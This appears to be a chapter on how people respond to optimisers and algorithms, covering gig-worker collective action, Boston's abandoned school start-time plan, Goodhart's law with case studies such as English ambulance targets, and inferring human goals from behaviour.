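A group that could succeed may still fail to form. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this problem to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people who share a goal will often leave the work to each other. Hardt and colleagues adapted his argument. Let joining cost c, and let outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit S(α) that members receive. Joining is worthwhile if

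S(α) − c > γS(α), which is the same as S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose that complete success is worth 1 to each person and that joining reduces a member's gain by 0.2. If outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group's success rate passes 0.4, so a union could pay the first members until the group reaches that point and then stop. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so nobody would join even if the plan were certain to work.

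The freelancers' dash is close to this second case, because anyone who hears about it can add it to their profile without having helped to plant it. The more widely members share the secret, the more likely the platform is to learn it too. The theory assumes that the firm trains on whatever data it receives, but a firm that spotted the dash could delete it before training. A group that forgot this would, like the tax agency, be failing to account for how the other side adapts.

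### Protective optimisation technologies

Research on fair algorithms usually relies on a firm to repair its own system, even though the firm may not want to. In 2020, Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues proposed a broader set of tools, called *protective optimisation technologies*, that let affected people reduce the harm the system causes without the firm's cooperation.

One of their examples was Leonia, a small town in New Jersey where navigation apps sent drivers through residential streets to avoid motorway traffic. They used optimisation to find changes to the town's roads that would make the detour slower than the motorway, so that the apps would stop recommending it. Their other example was a lender whose model turned down people who would have repaid. They looked for loans that a group could take out and repay so that the lender's next model, trained on those records,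 would make fewer such mistakes.

These tools also harm some people. Slowing traffic on a street delays its residents too, and the diverted cars may end up in the next town. A group that repays loans on other people's behalf needs money, which the applicants it wants to help may not have.

### Campaigns by platform workers

Workers have tried many of these ideas, but there is less evidence that they succeeded. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together to push up the price. The airport model shows why this could pay. In one simulated version, drivers come back on after at most 20 minutes, which ends the surge, and earn $13.64 an hour. That is less in total than they would earn with fuller cooperation, but their risk of a very low income is much lower. The television report did not measure how the tactic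 affected drivers' actual earnings.

Couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash organised a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging each other to refuse any order paying less than $7 and hoping the app would raise its offers. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) cites an April 2021 Bloomberg report on couriers' attempts to game the pay algorithm. The report is evidence that the campaign existed, but not that it raised pay. Free riding is a severe problem for such a campaign, because a courier who accepts the $6 orders that others refuse gets more work while the others wait.

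In 2020 Shipt, a grocery delivery company, replaced a pay formula that workers could check with one they couldn't. To measure the effect, workers sent screenshots of their pay to a tool built by Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT. More than 200 people contributed, and about two fifths of them were earning less than under the old formula. They had volunteered, so the share among all workers may have been different. By pooling their records, the contributors could still see that the change had lowered pay for many of them. No worker could have learned this from her own pay, since one person's bad month might just be bad luck.

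Hardt and colleagues cite studies of freelancers on Upwork who cooperate to give its algorithm favourable data, sometimes with the help of clients. They also cite work on browser extensions and forums where workers share information. These studies are good evidence of how people organise but not of how much their pay or ratings change as a result.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools used an optimiser to plan new start times. Without needing to alter any data, parents forced the district to abandon the plan before any school had changed its hours.

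Like many American districts, Boston staggers its start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. An MIT team had won a competition to improve the routes, and according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, its algorithm cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The district then asked the team to help with start times. Officials wanted fewer young children to finish late in the afternoon, and older pupils to start later because of research on teenagers' sleep. They also wanted to limit transport costs, which they said meant starting elementary schools earlier, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

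The Boston School Committee approved a plan on 6 December 2017. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) gives its expected results:

| | Existing times | Planned times |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |

To achieve this, the plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools. Some schools for younger children would start at 7.15 a.m. and finish early, so working parents would need childcare for more of the afternoon.

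Protests began soon after the announcement. WBUR (2017) described a contentious meeting at the district's headquarters on 13 December, where Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan as the most equitable choice for the whole school system. Two days later, the Associated Press (2017) reported that the district was reconsidering. On 22 December, sixteen days after the vote, Chang withdrew the plan. In his letter to families, reproduced in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he maintained that the schedule would have achieved its academic goal, but wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

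Chang's explanation suggests that the objective was faulty. The district's stated aims concerned schools' new hours, and none took account of how far those hours would move from the existing ones. An optimiser given those aims would change a school's hours for even a slight improvement in the total. The model of families' behaviour was also wrong, because it assumed they would accept any schedule the committee approved. The plan changed 105 schools at once, which gave parents across the city the same grievance on the same day and made it much easier for them to organise.

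The district kept using the routing algorithm, and MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* describes its spread to other districts.

### Whom the protesters represented

Opponents argued that the plan would hurt poor families most. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, reproduced the writer Johannah Haney's estimate of what earlier finishing times would cost. After-school care for two children at one YMCA was already more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line, and parents would need more hours of care. QUEST also disputed the claim that the plan was fair. The district's analysis showed that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose places at schools starting between 8 and 9 a.m., and the group asked whether spreading hardship equally made a plan good.

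Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the district's process, published on the day Chang withdrew the plan. In *Wired* the following year, he wrote that his view had changed after he learned more about the process from the researchers. He now thought that the existing times already favoured better-off families and that the protests had drowned out people who stood to gain. WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017) had reported support from some of those people. Many high school pupils and their parents celebrated the plan online, and one mother of three looked forward to having her children home earlier.

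Both sides could be right. A poor family would lose a larger share of its income to childcare, while a richer one would find it easier to attend meetings and get officials' attention. Settling the question would require the incomes of the families who objected and of those who stayed silent, which accounts of angry meetings do not include.

Free riding gives a more general reason to doubt that protesters are typical. A new timetable might cost 2,000 families $500 a year each and benefit 20,000 families by $80 a year each, for a total of $1 million in costs and $1.6 million in benefits. If campaigning takes up evenings that a family values at $100, a family that stands to lose $500 may well think it worthwhile. A family that stands to gain $80 never will, even if its presence would decide the matter. Officials would therefore meet only opponents, although the total gains exceed the losses.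 *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* cites a related point by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, that groups find it easier to act together when they are small, their members are similar, and they can punish members for shirking.

Protesters can also be wrong about the facts, or serve their own interests at other people's expense. If the 500 freelancers with the dash are not senior, they take jobs from people who are, and clients get worse work. Hardt and colleagues regard their approach as "decidedly not adversarial" because users are legitimately pursuing their own interests. But they acknowledge that their results are technically close to research on data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data. The same formula would let 100 fraudsters steer a platform as effectively as 100 underpaid workers.

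Ignoring opposition is still risky, because parents who speak for a minority can stop a plan, and what they say about childcare may be true.

### Consultation, appeal and human review

Planners can learn about opposition earlier by asking people. Boston did some of this. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee three weeks before the vote, included a section on the feedback the district had received. But asking people about aims is a poor way to predict how they will react to a particular schedule. A parent can sincerely want teenagers to sleep longer and still object when she learns that her six-year-old will start at 7.15. A draft timetable, with time to respond before the vote, would have revealed much more about how such parents would react.

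A right of appeal helps most when the system has made a mistake about one person, as when a platform closes a courier's account because it confused her with someone else. It helps less when the system has applied its rule correctly and the rule is the problem. Boston could hardly have settled appeals school by school, because the schools shared buses. Moving one school from 7.15 to 8.30 would have required another bus or a new time for another school, whose parents could then have appealed.

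Human reviewers may also simply approve what the system recommends. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. He warned that such policies can also make a flawed system look legitimate. Review is more useful if the reviewer has time to investigate and the authority to overrule the system.

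The European Union's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, gives individual and collective rights to people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) adds that the directive bans dismissal by algorithm. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system that monitors or evaluates workers. They may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union.

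Under the directive, the law also presumes that workers are employees where the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform must then prove otherwise, and that courts should look at how the work is done, including any automated monitoring, rather than at the contract's wording.

A directive requires each member state to pass its own laws, and most have not done so. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian summary of reporting by EUobserver, names Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only countries to meet the deadline of 2 December 2026. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that treat platform workers as employees. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a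 draft law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them, but employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive instead.

Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the delay was neither surprising nor especially dramatic. She was more concerned that some governments would use the new laws to weaken existing protections, and saw a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic.

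The duty to consult addresses the problem of groups more directly than individual appeals do, because representatives can object to a pay formula before anyone has to work under it. But workers need to have representatives, and Hardt and colleagues quote a warning from the sociologists Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor that such a varied and scattered workforce is hard to organise. A courier who works alone, for several apps and only for a few months, may never meet the people a platform consults on her behalf.

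## How the human response relates to Goodhart's law

The dash in a freelancer's profile works because the platform uses what people write about themselves as a measure of how senior they are. This kind of failure is usually called *Goodhart's law*, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The name now also covers failures in which nobody reacts to the measure, and those in which the measure is perfect but the model of people is wrong.

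### Goodhart and Campbell

The British monetary economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, that any statistical pattern an observer has found "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about the demand for money, meaning how the amount of money people and firms hold relates to a few variables such as income and interest rates.

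According to the Bank of England article *A transactions demand for money*, this relation looked stable in Britain at the end of the 1960s. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recalls that a colleague at the Bank had judged such equations accurate enough to guide policy. In 1971 the Bank replaced its direct limits on lending with a more competitive system. Economists then repeatedly criticised one another's equations, and a later Bank paper, *The long run determination of the UK monetary aggregates*, described the whole area as one of "structural breakdown".

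The money-demand relation may not have collapsed. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor added the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts to the equation. He found no sign that the 1971 reform had broken the relation, and his equation forecast 1981 to 1985 well. If he was right, banks had changed what they sold, customers had moved their money in response, and the older equations had no variable for this change.

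Goodhart's sentence does not say why regularities collapse. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, supply a reason: people change their conduct when they know that somebody will use the data they produce to control them. (They connect the law with Britain's monetary targets of the 1980s, but Goodhart's paper came first.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell's version of the law explicitly includes people. It says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both the indicator and the process it measures therefore get worse. For example, when a school drills its pupils for a test, the scores become a worse guide to what they know, and the quality of the lessons also falls.

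### Four forms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation destroys the statistical relation between a goal, G, and its proxy, M. They imagine a regulator who accepts only options whose M reaches some threshold.

| Form | Simple model | Needs people who respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | M = G + random error | No |
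| Extremal | G = M + x up to some value of M, and M + y beyond it | No |
| Causal | The regulator sets M, or something that links M to G | No, though people can be part of the mechanism |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals changes M, or changes which options the regulator sees | Yes |

The *regressional* form is the simplest. Suppose an exam score is the sum of merit and noise, which have equal variance and a mean of zero. A candidate who scores 2 has a merit of 1 on average, because half of a high score is typically luck. An examiner who knows this can halve every score to get an estimate of merit that is right on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

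In the *extremal* form, the relation holds over the range the analyst has observed but fails outside it. She may have fitted too simple a curve, leaving out terms that are tiny in her data but large at the extreme values an optimiser seeks. Or the relation itself may change at those values. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, predictions based on its readings will underestimate the damage from the strongest winds, even if they were accurate for weaker ones.

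In the *causal* form, the regulator's own action breaks the relation. A planner puts windmills where records show strong wind, and enough windmills in one place slow the wind. The planner may have understood the records perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three routes:

- The regulator changes a shared cause of the goal and the measure. If a teacher trains every pupil in exam technique, scores on two different tests will agree less than before, because technique no longer separates the pupils.
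- The regulator fixes a step between the goal and the measure, after which the measure no longer depends on the goal.
- The regulator sets the measure directly, as when a teacher rewrites the marks.

People can be part of a causal failure without opposing anyone. The patients who missed the clinic's early appointments made its attendance records misleading, but they weren't trying to change its timetable.

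### When candidates learn to add a point

Suppose every candidate in the exam now learns a trick that adds one point to their score. A score of 2 would have been a 1 without the trick, so it predicts a merit of 0.5. If the examiner keeps halving scores to correct for noise, she will predict a merit of 1, twice what she should, because halving doesn't correct for gaming.

If merit and noise each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, a pass mark of 2 originally admits about 8% of candidates, with an average merit of 1.3. Once the trick adds a point to every score, the same pass mark admits 24%, with an average merit of 0.9. The examiner can fix this by raising the pass mark to 3, because the ranking has not changed. The fix is harder if some candidates are better at the trick than others. If the gain still averages one point but varies as much as merit does, and is unrelated to merit, a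 score of 2 predicts a merit of a third. Subtracting a point from everyone then does not restore the ranking.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that models often treat other people's behaviour as noise or assume that there are no opponents. But on a test with a pass mark, noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, and it does not depend on where the pass mark is. Candidates who game the test raise their scores, and those just below the pass mark have the most reason to do so, as in strategic classification.

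### The adversarial subtypes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial form according to whether the regulator has given other people a reason to care about the measure. Where it has not, someone can still exploit the regulator's rule for purposes of their own. They name their main model of this after Campbell:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

R stands for the regulator, A for the other party (the agent), and X for the error in the regulator's measure. The agent knows how the regulator will choose and favours options with a high M_A. Suppose a ministry funds whichever road scheme has the highest forecast benefit, and a contractor has designs for four schemes, each with a true benefit of 10.

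| Scheme | Error in forecast (X) | Ministry's forecast | Contractor's profit (G_A) | M_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 13 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 | +3 | 13 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | +2 | −6 |
| 4 | −3 | 7 | −2 | +6 |

The contractor submits schemes 1 and 4, and the ministry funds scheme 1, which makes the contractor a profit. Submitting scheme 4 does the contractor no harm, because the ministry is sure to reject it. If the contractor had submitted all four, the ministry would have been just as likely to fund scheme 2, on which the contractor loses money. Nobody has falsified a forecast, and across all four schemes M_A is unrelated to profit. The two are related only among schemes with forecasts high enough for the ministry to accept. Manheim gives a real example of planning around a known optimiser. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance so that the electricity grid's pricing method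 produces prices that favour the owner, as the energy company Enron legally did.

The other subtypes arise when the regulator rewards the agent for the measure, which adds M_R to the agent's existing goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call these *cobra effects*, after a story about a reward for dead cobras. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored because it never used to vary. In the story, that cause is snake breeding.

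In the *non-causal* kind, the agent selects harder for the measure without changing the causes. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often stood to gain most. Turning such patients away improves a surgeon's record without any improvement in how they operate. Only about 2% of patients died, so one more death could greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year.

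### Were there any cobra breeders?

In a story that The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls apocryphal, British officials in Delhi offered money for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim it. When the officials found out, they cancelled the reward. The breeders then released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* makes the fullest case against the story that people bred snakes to collect bounties. The Indian conservation group searched nineteenth-century newspapers and government files and found that the bounties were real. Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. It paid for 74 snakes that March and for 425,057 the following March, then cut the rate and restricted the bounty to cobras, apparently to save money. A newspaper mentioned an allegation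 of breeding but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1887 naturalists told the Bombay government that breeding was "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched.

The group, which wants people to drop the term, found no prosecutions and no contemporary record of a breeding operation. Missing records don't prove that nobody ever bred a snake, but the only evidence for the story is rumour. In 1877, ten years before the naturalists replied, the Bombay government argued against higher rewards on the grounds that people might breed snakes. The best-known story about officials failing to foresee gaming may therefore have come from officials who expected gaming that was not happening.

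### One ambulance, four outcomes

An optimiser can have the wrong objective, the wrong model of people, or both. Suppose an emergency service has one new ambulance and three places to station it. The service wants to save lives, but its optimiser may instead maximise the number of calls the ambulance reaches within eight minutes.

In the valley, volunteers already save three people a year and will stand down if an ambulance arrives. In the town, people will start to ring about sprained ankles, which will keep the crew busy. At the shopping centre, security guards already ring whenever someone faints, so nothing will change.

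| Site | Extra lives saved a year, if people act as before | Extra lives actually saved | Quick responses, if people act as before | Actual quick responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 5 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Town | 4 | 3 | 400 | 250 |
| Shopping centre | 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

The optimiser picks the highest number in the column that matches its objective and its human model.

| | Right human model | Wrong human model |
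|---|---|---|
| Right objective (lives) | Town: forecasts 3 lives, saves 3 | Valley: forecasts 5 lives, saves 2 |
| Wrong objective (quick responses) | Shopping centre: forecasts 300 responses, makes 300, saves 1 life | Town: forecasts 400 responses, makes 250, saves 3 lives |

Correcting the human model saves one more life a year if the objective is right, but leads to two more deaths if the objective is wrong, because it moves the ambulance to where it can reach the most people who have fainted. The fourth case, which combines both errors, turns out well only by luck, and with other numbers their harms could add up. Still, improving an optimiser's model of people may not help if its objective is wrong.

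### Ambulance targets in England

English ambulance services were expected, by 2001, to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2002 the government built this target into its star ratings, which publicly scored each service from zero to three stars. Chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs.

Reported performance then improved quickly. Bevan and Hood note that some services had reached only 40% of these calls within eight minutes in 1999–2000, whereas the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same target without the ratings, and their services reached fewer than 60% of these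 calls in time. English response times hardly changed for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target.

Some of the improvement was false, because staff had "corrected" times that were slightly over eight minutes. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted the recorded times. The number of calls should have tailed off unevenly on either side of eight minutes, but in about a third of services it dropped suddenly just after eight minutes, and in some it also spiked just before. To test the suspicious cases, the inspectors used the number of calls recorded in the minute before the limit to predict the number in the minute after. Most of the services they judged to have a significant drop had fewer calls in that later minute than chance could easily explain.

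The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's performance by at most 6%. Since performance had risen by up to 20%, Bevan and Hamblin judge that much of the gain was real. They worry more about how services classified calls. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening (category A), and these made up less than 10% of emergency calls in some services and more than 50% in others. A service that reclassified the calls it could not reach in time would meet the target without responding any faster. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

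Other responses followed the rules. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more callers in eight minutes. Those callers did get help sooner, so the measure was accurate, but it gave too little weight to villagers who waited longer. Inspectors also heard that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes and saved the patient was counted as having failed, although survival does not drop suddenly at eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of Scottish cardiac arrests in which 6% of patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The study estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

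The ratings did not count survivors, so nobody knows how many lives the target saved. The harm is clearer at one hospital, which met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood describe the model of people behind targets like these by sorting managers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither report nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the aims and conceal what they do. A government that relies on targets assumes that most managers belong to the first two types and will stay there. But honest managers may start to game the targets once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, so the government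 can't reliably predict how they will respond to a target from how they behaved before it.

Bevan and Hamblin want governments to keep such targets. They argue that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if they have no reason to game it, and they point to the slower services in the rest of the United Kingdom. They criticise the government for doing so little about gaming it knew of. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 English services were still recording response times inaccurately. They suggest also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart, since faster responses without more restarts would be suspicious. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a later review cut the limit to seven minutes and based it on when the right vehicle arrives.

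### When harder selection stops helping

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how hard an optimiser can push a proxy, in the regressional form, before it gains nothing more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ (M = G + ξ) and look only at the options with the highest M. They call the effect *weak* if M and G become uncorrelated among those options, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* if the correlation turns negative, which makes it harmful.

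Which of these happens depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose 100,000 people sit the earlier exam, before anyone learns the trick, and a clerk mistakenly adds 10 points to the scores of 100 of them at random. The 1,000 highest scorers include those 100 and have an average merit of about 1.7. But the top 100 are almost all people who received the extra points, and their average merit is about zero, so an examiner who selected 100 people instead of 1,000 would lose the benefit of selecting by score.

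El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations, assuming in each that the error is unrelated to the goal. A *power law* is a distribution in which huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The correlation fades very slowly and the goal keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
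| Limited range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law, with rarer extremes than the goal | M remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, with much commoner extremes than the goal | M and G become negatively correlated |

A high correlation between a proxy and the goal gives little protection when large errors are common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for choosing about the top half of the options, and one with a correlation of 0.99 only for the top 14%. If the worst options also have the most extreme errors, selecting harder on the proxy can make outcomes worse without limit, as measured by the goal.

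Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal and classify cases by what happens to the goal itself. A case is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, as with the bell curves above. It is *weak* if the goal stays short of its maximum and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum, so a case that is strong in the earlier paper can be weak in theirs.

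In their example of a strong effect, the largest errors tend to occur with the smallest values of the goal. As the threshold m for M rises, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is higher when extreme errors are rarer. Doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter when b = 3 and to about an eighth when b = 4. Rarer extreme errors therefore make the average goal fall faster here, the reverse of their effect when error and goal are unrelated.

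None of these theorems accounts for people responding to the optimiser. They hold the distributions of goal and error fixed while the optimiser selects, and Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they considered no adversarial player. Candidates who learn to add a point to their scores change the distribution of the error. A few who found a way to add ten points would do what the clerk did, because the examiner was selecting on scores.

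El-Mhamdi and Hoang include a human response in their simulation of a content recommendation system. The user is most satisfied by items close to their current taste, but each item also shifts that taste towards itself. The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction and differ only in how much weight the user's original taste has. The measure gives it the weight of 50 items, but its true weight is five.

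El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings of the recommender, and the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting produced a true satisfaction of 56,539. The setting that scored highest on the measure was forecast to produce 61,099 but produced only 986, less than 2% of the best. They do not present such a simple model as compelling evidence about real recommenders. But its objective is exactly right, and the whole loss comes from underestimating how much the user would change.

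### Is it all Goodhart's law?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the simulation as a case of Goodhart's law, and there is a good argument for this. An optimiser has to choose between plans using forecasts of their results, so the forecast is a proxy for the result. An optimiser that searches hard enough will tend to find plans whose forecasts are too high, whether because of luck, a badly fitted curve or the assumption that people won't adapt. Goodhart's original wording also fits the tax agency with 200 audits. The agency had observed that one in five returns with the deduction was false, and this regularity collapsed when the agency used it to choose audits. The Lucas critique, published a year after Goodhart's paper, concerns the same kind of collapse.

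Strathern's wording does not fit the tax agency, though, because the agency's count of false returns was as good a measure after the policy as before. The emergency service that chose the valley also counted lives correctly. If its managers blamed Goodhart's law in the popular sense, they would look for a better measure, when they needed to ask the volunteers what the volunteers would do. Managers who chose the shopping centre would need a better measure, because their objective counts faints and asking the volunteers would not fix that. The examiner who faces only noise needs neither a new measure nor a survey, because halving the scores is enough.

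The single label "Goodhart's law" is therefore a reasonable warning against trusting a forecast just because it is the highest, but a poor guide to what needs fixing. Comparing the forecast with the result helps to tell the failures apart, as with the two tax agencies. But noise alone makes the highest of many forecasts too high on average, so an analyst should estimate the shortfall expected from noise before attributing any of it to the human model. An accurate forecast doesn't show that the human model is right either, since the town's car park kept meeting its forecasts even though its human model was wrong.

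## Where an optimiser's model of people comes from

The emergency service that sent its ambulance to the valley could have asked the volunteers whether they would carry on. When an optimiser deals with thousands of people, its designers can seldom ask each of them, so they need another way to model how people will respond. They can assume a formula for how people choose, train artificial agents to respond to the policy in a simulation, or use a language model to play the people. Each method captures only some kinds of adaptation.

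### Inferring goals from choices

The most common formula is the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If option c is worth r(c) to someone, and C is the set of options open to her, she chooses c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

The constant β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best one. If one of two options is worth 1 more to her than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

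An optimiser can also use the formula in reverse, to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and finds the behaviour. Suppose the clinic with the early appointments wants to know whether a patient prefers mornings or evenings. It initially treats the two as equally likely, and assumes that her preferred time is worth 1 more to her than the other and that β is 1. One morning booking raises the probability that she prefers mornings from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%.

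Designers have optimisers infer their objectives from people's behaviour because people find it hard to write down everything they want a machine to do. But if such an optimiser's model of people is wrong, its objective will be wrong too. In other systems these errors can occur separately. The tax agency with 200 audits, for example, had the right objective but a wrong model of people. If the patient booked mornings only because the website had no evenings left, the clinic would be 95% sure of a preference she may not have, and might replace its evening appointments with morning ones.

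### How much a small error costs

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so goal inference is useful only if it can tolerate some error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. It measures the error in a human model by the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

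The discouraging theorem covers choices on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a dial. For any set of records, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose goal the optimiser gets badly wrong. The squared distance between her true goal and the inferred one is more than half the maximum the problem allows.

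An almost perfect model of people can still mislead an optimiser if the model's error falls exactly where the data are. Suppose people who want a warm room set the thermostat at about 24 degrees, and people who want a cool one set it at about 16, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. But one time in a million, people who want a cool room choose a setting within a particular band near 24 degrees that is a billionth of a degree wide. A model that leaves out this habit is almost perfect. If the only recorded setting falls in that band, though, the setting is about 5,000 times as likely to have come from someone who wants a cool room as from someone who wants a warm one. An optimiser using the model will conclude the opposite and heat the room.

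Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence unlikely in practice. Their encouraging theorem rules it out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a goal becomes more important to someone, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. If the condition holds with constant c, which measures how sharply the evidence favours one goal over its neighbours, then

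average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The average on the right covers only situations the person actually gets into. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error, so the designer has to cut the model's error to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

A linear limit on a model's error can still be very loose. Suppose the human model assumes that people know how likely each consequence of their actions is, when they actually misjudge the odds. Hong and colleagues show that the resulting error in the model is at most 2AR/(1 − γ)² times the size of the misjudgement, where A is the number of possible actions, R is the largest reward, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 40,000.

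Some ordinary strategic behaviour also breaks the condition. A buyer who likes a house a little may show more interest than one who doesn't like it, but a desperate buyer may feign indifference to keep the price down. As desire grows, looking indifferent becomes less likely and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

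They also tested the idea on data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They trained a program to imitate the pooled play, including the tendency to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An optimiser then had to infer where the landing pad was. Its error shrank as its human model came closer to this program, with no sign of a sudden failure. But none of the players had any reason to hide where they were trying to land.

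### Biased people and missing options

Larger errors occur when people are consistently biased and the optimiser treats their mistakes as random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's goals well enough to check what the optimiser infers. They found that applying the Boltzmann model to biased people could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their goals. In one example, a simulated person plans only a few steps ahead and goes to a small reward nearby because she has not considered a larger one further off. The optimiser infers that she values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

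A person's bias could help an optimiser infer their goals if it modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead merged into the same gap however much they cared about speed, so watching them revealed almost nothing about their goals. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake and the rest merged. With four possible goals, a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. Watching the far-sighted drivers typically left that probability at 25%, while watching the most short-sighted ones typically raised it to 50%. Chan and colleagues also found that an optimiser that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did better than one that used the Boltzmann model.

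The list of options, C, is also an assumption. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

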